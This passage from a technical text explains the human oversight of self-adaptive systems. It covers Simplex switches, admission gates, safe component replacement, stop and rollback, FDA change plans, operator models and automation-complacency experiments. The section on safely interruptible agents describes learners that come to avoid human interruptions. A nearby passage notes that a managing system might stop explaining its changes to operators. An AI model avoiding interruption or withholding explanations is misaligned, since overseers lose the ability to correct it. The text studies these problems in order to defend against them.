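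Designers also have to decide when the unverified controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the danger passes, control may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out moving parts. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. That condition can be an operator's decision to hand control back, made after the emergency, when there is more time to assess the problem.

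### The controller may change, but the rest may not

This arrangement suits systems that modify themselves because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes the purpose of runtime assurance for controllers that learn as restricting their authority, leaving open whether anyone can fully verify them.

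The fallback has to stay intact, however. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the switching software, the simple component runs on time, and it works despite all the faults that the engineers have allowed for. The first requires a protected core that the self-modifying system cannot change.

A protected core can still go out of date if the equipment around it changes. The safe set depends on how the physical system responds to commands. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can alter this response so that the original Simplex design no longer works. Structural adaptation could have the same effect. If the car in the example had brakes a fifth weaker than its model assumed, it would need 2.025 metres to stop from its starting speed. It would have been unsafe before the first check, but the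 switch would still have let it accelerate.

Designers can allow for variation that they know about. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did so for a robot that must stay within one metre of a planned path. The backup controller's ability to recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they divided the possible bends into ranges and calculated a safe region for each. While the robot is moving, the switch uses only the states that are safe in every range the robot may meet during a recovery. These states form a region at least as large as one that must work for every possible bend, so the unverified controller can run for longer.

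The robot also has more than one verified controller, and any one of them can approve a proposed command. Jäger and colleagues tested the design in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot, and report that it stayed safe when they introduced faults. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13, less than a tenth of the time between commands. But the method holds only for the range of conditions the designers fixed in advance, so a robot that evolved beyond it would need a new analysis.

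Safety filters and blending architectures intervene more gently than a switch. A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible, while a blending architecture mixes the commands of both controllers. Hobbs and colleagues value safety filters because they intervene smoothly. Jäger and colleagues prefer the switch because a filter may have to solve a difficult optimisation problem within each control period, and blended commands can cancel each other out. A switch also helps oversight because an operator can easily see which controller is active.

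The same reasoning could apply to DCAS, although it has no simple law of motion. The managing system might be allowed to rearrange nodes and devices only while the service could still return to its last tested arrangement before gaps in the data began to matter, say within ten minutes.

### Who may override the limiter

The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

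Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. The pilot can start a recovery manoeuvre, interrupt one, choose between two levels of protection or turn the system off. The manoeuvre is always the same, and pilots know it from their training.

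Timing mattered as much as control. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would not find an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single needless recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

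An off switch for a limiter makes sense when the person using it can see the actual conditions. It makes less sense to give that switch to the automatic system the limiter is supposed to restrain. In a self-adaptive system, only people, not the managing system, should be able to override the limiter. The log should record every override, and each override should expire, like the temporary interventions described earlier.

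### Controlling Concurrent Change: checking a change before it happens

Simplex lets a controller change and limits the consequences. An admission gate instead checks a proposed change and determines whether it takes effect or persists. The part being changed cannot interfere with the gate. Controlling Concurrent Change, a framework from a research group at the Technical University of Braunschweig, Germany, builds such a gate into embedded systems such as the computers in cars. Manufacturers normally test a combination of software in the laboratory before they release it. The framework moves part of this testing into the vehicle, so the vehicle can accept new components while in service.

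The framework keeps a model of the system separate from the running system. Every component comes with a contract, a machine-readable description of what it offers and what it needs. The contract covers, for example, the services the component uses, its processor time and memory, its deadlines, and its safety and security requirements. The model also describes the hardware and which components run where.

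When someone proposes a change, a part called the multi-change controller works out a new configuration in the model and analyses it from several viewpoints, including timing, safety and security. The configuration has to pass every analysis before it reaches the running system. If it fails, the controller can try another configuration, such as one with a component on a different processor. If none passes, the controller rejects the change and the existing configuration keeps running.

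A timing calculation shows why the name includes the word "concurrent". Suppose a braking task needs 5 milliseconds of processor time every 20 milliseconds and must finish within 12 milliseconds. A more urgent task interrupts it for 2 milliseconds every 10. Two suppliers each propose a new component that would also interrupt it for 2 milliseconds every 10.

- With either new component alone, the braking task finishes after 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 milliseconds, which is acceptable.
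- With both, the work adds up to 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 milliseconds. That runs past the 10-millisecond mark, when all three urgent tasks start again and add 6 more. The braking task finishes after 17 milliseconds and misses its deadline.

The two changes fail together, although each passes on its own and the processor would be busy only 85 per cent of the time. A person who approved the two requests separately would probably not notice this, so the gate has to examine the combined configuration.

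Such a gate depends on accurate contracts. If a supplier states that a component needs 2 milliseconds when it sometimes needs 4, the analysis will approve a configuration that fails. The framework therefore also monitors the running system and compares its behaviour with the model. People mainly write the contracts and decide which analyses a change must pass. This gives them considerable control, but they exercise it long before the change, and an operator on the day may know something that the contracts don't cover. Similar gates can control software agents that rewrite their own instructions, although it is much harder to specify what those gates should check.

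### Why a component needs to be quiescent before replacement

An approved change still has to happen at a safe moment. If software halts a component in the middle of a task, another component may wait forever for an answer, or one part may record a transfer that another part never received. Even if the new component is flawless, the change may leave the system in a state that neither version could have produced.

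*The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) addresses how to remove a component safely from a running system. It models a system as connected components that affect one another only through exchanges called transactions. One component starts each transaction, which finishes within a bounded time. A component is *passive* if it has finished every transaction it started and will start no more, although it still responds to transactions that others start. It is *quiescent* if, in addition, it is not serving any transaction and no other component has started or will start one that needs it. The system can safely remove a quiescent component because no transaction involving it is in progress or will start.

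A component cannot become quiescent on its own, because other components may keep sending it work. The managing system must make the component passive, along with everything that can start a transaction with it, directly or through other components.

Suppose that each DCAS node has a writer, a component that takes readings from the pollers and stores them in the database, and that an engineer wants to replace it. A safe replacement could go as follows:

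1. Load the new writer next to the old one, without connecting it.
2. Make the pollers and the old writer passive. They finish the transactions they have started and begin no new ones.
3. Wait until the old writer has stored every reading it has received. It is now quiescent.
4. Copy any information that the new writer needs, such as the number of the last reading stored.
5. Disconnect the pollers from the old writer and connect them to the new one.
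6. Activate the new writer, then the pollers.
7. Remove the old writer, after saving a copy in case of a rollback.

The wait in step 3 lasts until the slowest transaction finishes. A poller waiting for a device that does not respond could therefore delay the replacement, and without a time limit the system might never reach quiescence. The interface should show operators what the system is still waiting for and let them wait, cancel or force the change. Anyone who forces it should know which readings will be lost.

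Quiescence can also be disruptive, since every component that might use the one being replaced has to pause. In 2007 Yves Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a weaker condition called tranquillity, under which a component can be replaced during a transaction that another component started, if it has not yet taken part or has already finished its part. This interrupts less work, but in a busy system a component may never become tranquil, in which case the fallback is to wait for quiescence.

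### Stop, fallback and rollback

People often ask for "a way to stop the system" when they need one of three different things.

| | What it does | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts a change, or the process that produces changes | Bad changes are still coming | May leave a change half finished |
| Fallback to a safe state | Moves the system to a condition, or a simpler controller, known to be safe | Danger is close and the cause is unclear | The system usually does less useful work |
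| Rollback | Returns the system to an earlier recorded version or state | The trouble began with a known change | The earlier version may no longer fit the circumstances |

A design should specify exactly what a stop halts. If an operator halts only the managing system in DCAS, the pollers continue to collect data under the current settings, but if the operator halts all of DCAS, readings are lost. Stopping only the managing system should be easy, and stopping the whole system should take more effort. A stop should also let the current step finish, or undo it, unless the step is itself the danger.

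A system may have to keep moving in its safe state. A ground vehicle can park, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues mention circular holding patterns for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. A holding pattern uses fuel, so it is safe only for a limited time. For DCAS, a reasonable safe state would be a fixed allocation of devices with standard polling rates and automatic scaling switched off. This would waste some capacity, but an operator could understand it quickly.

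Rollback restores the system's own software, settings or data. It cannot recall what has already reached the outside world:

- Readings that DCAS failed to take remain missing.
- A dose of medicine stays in the patient, and a drone that has dropped its flotation device no longer has it.
- Money spent on extra nodes is gone, as are fuel and battery charge.
- Other people and systems may have acted on a message before anyone withdrew it.

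Some of these effects allow a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction, but that action carries its own risks. Engineers can make rollback more useful by delaying irreversible effects until they have seen that the change works. For example, a new DCAS writer could store its readings in a separate table for the first hour.

An old version can also be unsuited to the system's current conditions. Restoring a state recorded before ten devices joined may detach them, and an old program may not be able to read data that a newer one has written. A rollback is itself a change, so it should go through the admission gate like any other. In an emergency, engineers should usually stop further changes first, then fall back to a safe state, and roll back once someone has checked that the earlier version still suits current conditions. They need to rehearse all three steps because stops and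 fallbacks have failed in service.

### How interruptions can distort what a system learns

Stopping a system that learns by trial and error raises a further difficulty, because the system can learn from the stop. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns more reward. When it rains, a person interrupts the robot and brings it in. These interruptions make going outside appear less rewarding than it is, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

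Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's behaviour: in certain states, and with some probability, the agent follows an outside instruction instead of its own choice. Roughly, an agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted. It does not learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

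Whether this holds depends on a detail of the learning rule. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both maintain an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action they move the estimate towards a target. If *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ the next state and γ a factor that makes later rewards count for less, the targets are:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) among all actions *a*′ available in *s*′
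- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning considers the best action that was available, while Sarsa considers the one that happened, including one forced by an interruption.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Sorting indoors is worth 6. Stepping outside brings no immediate reward, but from there the robot can fetch a box, which is worth 10, or return empty-handed, which is worth 2. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and a person forces the robot back on half its trips.

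- Q-learning values stepping outside at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot goes out.
- Sarsa values it on average at 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 2) = 5.4, so the robot stays indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by having its target use an action drawn from the agent's uninterrupted behaviour, even when an interruption has forced a different action.

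The proof for Q-learning requires demanding conditions. There must be a finite number of states, which the agent can tell apart, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions may depend only on the current state. The result applies to what the agent learns in the long run and does not cover its early behaviour.

Interruptions must also leave the agent some chance to learn what would have happened without them. If a person stopped the robot on every rainy day from the start, it would never learn the value of fetching boxes in the rain. Orseau and Armstrong therefore raise the probability of interruption gradually towards certainty. In one schedule that works, the robot continues uninterrupted with probability 1/√*n* on its *n*th visit to a state, and tries a random action with the same probability. Both happen together with probability 1/*n*, and because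 the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the robot never stops gathering the experience it needs. Even on this schedule the robot must sometimes work in the rain, which a safety officer may reasonably refuse to allow.

Modern learning systems often estimate values with neural networks instead of a table with one entry per state, and the proof does not automatically extend to them. The theorem also does not ensure that the stop mechanism works or that stopping the robot halfway through a task is safe. A safely interruptible robot plans as if nobody will interrupt it, so it has no reason to keep its boxes close to the door in case of rain. Given this result, engineers whose managing system learns from periods when an operator has taken over should still check whether its learning rule treats the operator's actions as its own.

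### Limits agreed before deployment: the FDA's change control plans

Medical device makers in the United States can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on the limits of future changes. A significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which fits poorly with software that makers may want to retrain every few months. At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes certain changes in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

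The FDA issued its final guidance for AI-enabled device software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. A *description of modifications* states the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. It says whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and whether they will apply to all devices or differ between sites or patients.
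2. A *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. It covers the management of data, retraining, the evaluation of performance with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and the procedure for updates, including how users will learn of them.
3. An *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

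For example, software might look for signs of eye disease in photographs from one model of camera, and a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for two more models. The protocol could require test images from at least three clinics, a minimum accuracy for each camera, and no loss of accuracy on the original one. Under the plan, the manufacturer could release the retrained version and record the change only if the version met these criteria. Software that began to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan, because the changes have to keep the device within its intended use.

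The plan works as an admission gate run by people at the FDA and the manufacturer. The FDA judges the limits and tests once, before any of the changes exist, and the manufacturer then applies them to each change. The plan needs to be specific because the FDA could not assess one that simply allowed "improvements to the algorithm". The guidance therefore favours a limited number of changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

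The law does not require a person to approve each update, and the guidance accepts that software may implement some changes automatically. A hospital may therefore receive a device whose behaviour changes under an agreement to which the hospital is not a party. The guidance recommends that the labelling state that the device has an authorised plan and that the manufacturer keep users informed as it makes changes. A clinician who has learned where the old version tends to go wrong needs that information before relying on the new one.

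## Formal models of when to involve a person

An engineer who can build an approval step or a manual procedure still has to decide when to use it. A trained operator may do a job better than the software, but may also take longer or fail. A few research groups have built mathematical models that compare the likely results of involving a person and leaving the work to the machine. The most fully worked example is the analysis of DCAS by Cámara and colleagues, which compares manual and automatic scaling out.

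### Opportunity, willingness and capability

The analysis describes a human participant with three kinds of attributes, adapted from Eskins and Sanders's 2011 model for computer security problems.

- **Opportunity** is whether the person can do the task at all at that moment. In DCAS, an operator has to be on site and not busy with something else.
- **Willingness** covers passing conditions such as stress, fatigue or workload. The DCAS model uses a stress level from 0 to 10.
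- **Capability** covers lasting attributes such as training, which the model measures from 0 to 1.

Opportunity is a yes-or-no condition. If it holds, the chance that the operator succeeds in adding a node is

*p* = willingness × capability,

where willingness is (10 − stress)/10. Capability equals the training level between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8 it rises to 1, and below 0.4 it falls to a third of the training level. An operator with training of 0.6 and stress of 5 therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The model makes no distinction between an operator who ignores the request and one who tries and fails, since in both cases the new node is missing.

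### Writing the operator into an adaptation plan

Stitch is the language for writing adaptation plans in Rainbow, a framework for building self-adaptive systems. A *tactic* in Stitch is a single action, with a condition that must hold before it starts and an effect that shows whether it worked. A *strategy* combines tactics into a decision tree and sets how long to wait for each effect. Cámara and colleagues added the human attributes to this language, so a tactic can require a free operator just as it can require a free node.

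Their strategy for scaling out with an operator runs as follows:

1. Check that some devices have no node and that the active nodes are full.
2. Pick an inactive node and an operator who is on site and free, and send the operator a text message asking for the node.
3. Wait 50 seconds.
4. If some devices still have no node, run the automatic tactic and wait 10 seconds.
5. If that fails as well, end with an error.

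Fifty seconds is very little time for someone to read a message and finish the manual procedure, so the example is better read as a demonstration of the method than as a staffing plan.

A successful manual scale-out adds 150 requests per second, against 80 for the automatic tactic, because the operator can also move devices that already have a node. Either one adds a dollar an hour to operating costs. The system's utility at any moment is

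*U* = 0.8 × (requests per second ÷ maximum) + 0.2 × (1 − active nodes ÷ maximum).

The two tactics cost the same, so the choice between them depends on performance, delay and the chance of failure. Delay matters more when the extra capacity is needed only briefly. Suppose the manual tactic takes its full 50 seconds, the automatic one takes its full 10, and the operator is certain to succeed. Counting only the extra requests, the manual tactic overtakes the automatic one after about 96 seconds, when 150 × (96 − 50) roughly equals 80 × (96 − 10). For a shorter surge in demand, the automatic tactic is the better choice, even with an operator who never fails.

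### The game and its solution

Cámara and colleagues modeled the plan as a stochastic multiplayer game, in which players take turns and chance decides the outcome of some moves. One player is the system, including the operator, which tries to collect as much utility as possible over the run. The other player is the environment, which tries to keep that total low.

PRISM-games, a probabilistic model checker, then solves the game. It calculates probabilities and expected values from the model's possible states, rather than from a sample of runs as an ordinary simulation would. Here it calculates the largest expected total utility that the system player can guarantee by the end of the run, whatever the environment does. The researchers repeated the calculation for many combinations of stress and training, each over 200 units of time.

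In principle, model checking a stochastic game gives a worst-case guarantee. Cámara, Garlan and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Self-Adaptation Via Model Checking of Stochastic Games*, recommend the method for finding a design's best and worst cases before it is built. In the DCAS game, however, the environment only advances the clock. It cannot slow the network or disconnect a device, so the results show how the operator and system perform under random events, without an adversarial environment.

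Putting the operator and the system on the same side is also a strong assumption. Cámara and colleagues acknowledge that people may have motives that conflict with policy, and they planned to model the operator as a separate player in later work.

### When manual scale-out wins

| Policy | Average total utility |
|---|---|
| Always automatic | 112.75 |
| Always ask the operator first | 114.66 |
| Whichever is better for the operator's stress and training | 118.17 |

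The automatic version scores the same for every combination of operator training and stress, because it is assumed to always work. Asking the operator first scores above 140 with full training and no stress, and it is the better policy in 45 per cent of the combinations. It is never better when stress is above 8 or training is below 0.4. Within those limits, a more stressed operator needs more training for asking first to be the better policy.

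These boundaries imply that manual scale-out becomes worthwhile once the operator's chance of success passes a threshold somewhere between 13 and 20 per cent. An operator with training just under 0.4 and no stress succeeds with probability 0.13, and the automatic version is still better. A fully trained operator at stress level 8 succeeds with probability 0.20, and the manual version can be better.

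| Training | Stress | Chance of success | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.80 | Ask the operator |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.30 | Ask the operator |
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.12 | Automatic |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 | Automatic |

It may seem odd to call on someone who will probably fail. The reason is that failure costs little in this model. If *S* is the total utility after the operator succeeds, *F* the total after the operator fails and the automatic tactic takes over, and *A* the total from using the automatic tactic at once, then for a single attempt the manual version wins when

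*p* > (*A* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*).

A failed attempt mostly wastes time, so *F* is not far below *A* and the threshold is low. The averages fit this account, since asking the operator gains about 12 points over the automatic version where it is better and loses only about 6 where it is worse. The model leaves out the possibility that a failed attempt could disconnect working devices, which would lower *F* and raise the threshold. Restarting active nodes by hand carries some risk of this.

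Cámara and colleagues report that choosing case by case between the automatic version and asking the operator brings an average improvement of 8.93 points, or nearly 8 per cent over either policy alone. But 8.93 points is the average gap between the better and the worse policy in each case, and nobody would adopt the worse policy every time. The gain is 5.42 points (4.8 per cent) over always using the automatic version, and 3.51 points (3.1 per cent) over always asking the operator. A company deciding whether to bring an operator into an automatic system should use the 4.8 per cent figure and weigh it against the operator's wages, which the utility function omits.

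Different priorities would lead to different decisions about when to involve a person. In related work on Rainbow, *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems* reports that outcomes can vary with business preferences and how people take part.

### When an explanation is worth its cost

The DCAS operator carries out a change, while an operator on the loop judges changes that the system has chosen. An explanation may help with that judgment, but it takes time to read and may delay the change.

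Some designs involve the operator when an explanation is needed. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) describes the MAB-EX loop (monitor, analyse, build, explain), modelled on MAPE-K. The loop monitors the system, determines whether someone needs an explanation and, if so, builds one and presents it. Building and presenting are separate steps, so different people can receive different versions. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that the recipient may also be another system.

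Even when an operator needs an explanation, it may be better not to give one if the delay would do more damage than a wrong decision. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) models this trade-off for a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests to make it unusable. The model represents an explanation by its effect on the operator's ability to take part in the adaptation. A planner then calculates whether adding the explanation to a strategy raises the expected utility of the whole system.

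A companion paper, *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020), describes each explanation by its content, effect and cost. The cost includes delay and the possibility that the operator misjudges, for example by overriding a correct change.

A simplified version shows how such a calculation works. Let *b* be the probability that a proposed change is bad. The explanation raises the operator's chance of catching a bad change by *h*, but also raises the chance of blocking a good one by *f*. If a bad change costs *L*, a blocked good change costs *K*, and reading the explanation costs *D* in delay and effort, the explanation is worth giving when

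*b* × *h* × *L* > (1 − *b*) × *f* × *K* + *D*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 0.3, *f* is 0.02, *L* is $1,000, *K* is $500 and *D* is $15. If 10 per cent of changes are bad, an explanation has an expected benefit of $30 and an expected cost of $9 + $15 = $24, so the operator should get it. If 5 per cent are bad, the benefit is $15 and the cost is $24.50, so the system should act without explaining. The benefit and cost are equal when about 8 per cent of changes are bad. A managing system that improved with experience could fall below that rate and stop explaining its changes, and its operators would then have less chance to notice if it got worse again. A fixed minimum of explanations would guard against this, at a small loss as measured by the formula.

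These papers compute the expected utility of a strategy with and without an explanation, given assumed effects on the operator. In *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems*, Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022) extend the evaluation to a realistic industrial control system. None of the three abstracts mentions a trial with operators, and the evidence for the method comes from modelled scenarios. According to SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #10*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon designed and piloted a study with people, but it concerned another method, in which users ask the system why it did one thing and not another.

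A system can also warn operators before it needs them. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* models a notice that lets an operator start to understand a task in advance. The operator may ignore the notice, so the planner has to account for that chance, along with the operator's training and the state of the system.

### How many systems one person can serve

All these models cover one decision at a time. An operator who is available in the model may in practice be looking after a dozen other systems.

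Researchers who study the control of several robots by one person use a simple measure called fan-out, the number of systems that one person can serve:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a system can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore acceptable performance. Suppose a DCAS installation can run alone for 28 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. The operator can attend to seven others during those 28 minutes, so one person can handle eight installations in total, a fan-out of 28 ÷ 4 + 1 = 8.

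This is an upper limit because it leaves out the time a person needs to switch between systems and recall what each was doing. If that takes a minute, each visit lasts 5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 6. An operator who serves the maximum number is also busy every minute, so one visit that runs long will delay all the others.

Neglect time is hard to estimate for self-adaptive systems, because past operation is a poor guide once a system has changed its own decision logic. If neglect time dropped from 28 minutes to 12 after an update, the same operator could serve only four installations instead of eight. Staggering updates would keep the installations from all needing close attention in the same week.

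### Reviewing changes as a queue

Proposed changes arrive irregularly, so a reviewer who is fast enough on average can still fall far behind. Fan-out does not account for this because it assumes that demands on the operator arrive in an orderly rotation.

The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It has one reviewer, who takes changes in the order they arrive. Changes arrive at random, independently of one another, and the length of a review also varies at random. If changes arrive at an average rate of λ an hour and the reviewer can complete μ an hour, the mean delay from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

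*W* = 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours.

The figures below are hypothetical. The reviewer completes 15 reviews an hour, or one every four minutes, when there is work to do.

| Changes per hour | Share of time busy | Mean delay | Reviews that take over 5 minutes to finish | Reviews that take over 30 minutes to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes | 66% | 8% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 78% | 22% |
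| 14 | 93% | 1 hour | 92% | 61% |

Increasing the rate from 12 to 14 changes an hour adds a sixth to the work but triples the delay. At 15 or more, the queue and the delay keep growing.

Whether an average delay of 20 minutes is acceptable depends on how soon a bad change does harm. Requiring approval before a change takes effect delays good changes as well as bad ones, while reviewing it afterwards lets a bad change do damage until the review is finished. Suppose bad changes begin to cause harm 30 minutes after they take effect. Even though the average delay is under 30 minutes, a reviewer who receives 12 changes an hour will be too late for more than a fifth of the bad ones, even if every verdict is right.

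The reviewer would do worse with the five-minute limit for approving a new DCAS node, answering only 22 per cent of requests in time at 12 changes an hour if all requests stayed in the queue. Most plans would go ahead by default before the reviewer answered.

An engineer can also work backwards from the deadline. To finish 95 per cent of reviews within 30 minutes, the reviewer should receive no more than about nine changes an hour, which leaves 40 per cent of the working time free. This free time keeps the queue short, though a manager may see it as waste.

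Speeding up reviews to 20 an hour would also cut the mean delay for 14 changes from an hour to 10 minutes, though a hurried reviewer may miss more. If an automatic admission gate settled half of the 14 instead, the mean delay would fall to seven and a half minutes at the original review pace. Engineers could also put the changes with the shortest time to harm at the front of the queue.

Real delays can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. If every review took exactly four minutes, the mean delays would be 12 and 32 minutes instead of 20 and 60. But one disturbance can set off many adaptations at once, so changes in a self-adaptive system tend to come in bursts, which lengthen the delay. A network fault that slowed responses from 30 devices could create two hours of review work in a minute.

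### How far to trust the human parameters

A formal model can show which variables matter and where the best policy changes if its description of people is roughly right, but that description has to come from outside the model. Cámara and colleagues chose the formulas for willingness and capability themselves, tested no operators, and named live experiments as future work.

Some of the results follow directly from the choice of formulas. The rule against calling on anyone with training below 0.4 arises because the capability formula drops sharply at that point, from 0.4 to 0.13. If capability had equalled training throughout, an unstressed operator with training of 0.3 would have succeeded often enough to be the better choice. The finding that stress and training can offset each other is more robust, because it would hold under many different formulas.

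The model also keeps stress constant during a run, so an operator never tires from being asked too often. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning*, model people in more detail. In their hospital example, a robot escorts a patient and fetches equipment with a doctor. The patient tires while walking and recovers while standing, at rates that depend on age and health. The probability that the patient ignores the robot's suggestions depends on whether the patient is focused or inattentive.

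A richer model has too many combinations to check one by one, so Bersani and colleagues estimate the chance of success by simulating a sample of them. They then use the results to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, to predict whether a mission will succeed. It produces predictions far faster than the model checker, and standard techniques for interpreting classifiers show which factors drive a prediction. An operator might learn that a mission is likely to fail mainly because the robot's battery is low. But even an accurate classifier reproduces the behaviour of the simulated patients, so if real patients tire faster, both it and the model checker will be wrong.

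Engineers can still use a model to work out how precisely they need to measure people. In DCAS, the policy changes at a success rate between 13 and 20 per cent. Suppose an operator adds a node successfully in eight of ten drills. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, which is entirely above the threshold, so more drills would not change the decision. If the operator succeeds in only three of ten, the interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. That range includes the threshold, so the engineers would need more drills before they could choose. The drills would have to reproduce the stress of a real shift, and someone would have to repeat them after any change to DCAS that altered the operator's task.

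## Laboratory experiments on people who supervise automation

A formal model needs the operator's chance of success as an input, but that chance may depend on the automation itself. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that it does, writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who see operators as unreliable try to automate their work, but leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operators must then monitor the automatic equipment and take over when it fails. These cases are rare and hard, and automation takes away the practice and awareness that operators need to handle them.

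### What Bainbridge predicted

Taking manual control of a plant requires skill. An experienced operator can move its output to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. The operator then has trouble telling whether an odd reading means the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

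Operators also need to understand the process, which they learn by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Operators need to know the plant's current state too. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm cannot do this.

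Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log may not help, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and can take more factors into account than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

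Her paper is an argument supported by earlier studies and examples from industrial plants, but experiments can test much of it. If she was right, people should miss more failures after the automation has worked steadily for a while. People who have only been watching should know less about the system's state and recover more slowly when the automation fails. Both effects should grow as the automation does more of the work.

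### Missed failures when automation is steady

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch the failures of an automatic monitor. Forty participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

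In some conditions the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. In others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than those with the alternating routine. The researchers called this complacency, meaning that people stop checking automation that has been behaving predictably.

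Consistency seems to have mattered more than quality, since the routine performed poorly throughout one of the constant conditions. An operator may therefore become complacent about a system with well-known weaknesses, as long as it stays the same from day to day.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This qualifies Bainbridge's point about vigilance, because these participants could watch well for half an hour, although malfunctions are far more frequent in a laboratory session than in a well-run plant. An operator who looks after DCAS will usually have other work, and so is more like the participants who became complacent.

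Bainbridge rejected the idea of keeping operators alert by making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting the system. She also described an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Designers therefore have to prevent excessive distrust as well as complacency among operators.

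Laboratory experiments may also overstate how well people supervise automation. People often miss the first failure of an automatic system and detect later ones more reliably. Most experiments present several failures in a session to collect enough data, so participants soon learn to expect them. A supervisor whose system fails once a year would probably do worse.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

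People can also be slow to deal with a failure after they notice it. Human-factors researchers usually explain this through situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. One way to measure it is to pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask participants questions such as which valve is open.

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris reported an experiment in which students carried out a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. The experiment compared five levels of control, from deciding alone to full automation. The expert system then failed, and the students had to continue by hand. Those with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control students had kept was a major influence on how much awareness they lost, and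 they lost less at intermediate levels of automation than under full automation.

Endsley and Kiris attributed the problem partly to a change from active to passive processing of information. People who choose a route themselves look up the facts they need, but when they watch a program choose, they may see the same facts without working out what they imply. Automation can also change the feedback people receive, and complacency can make them look less often.

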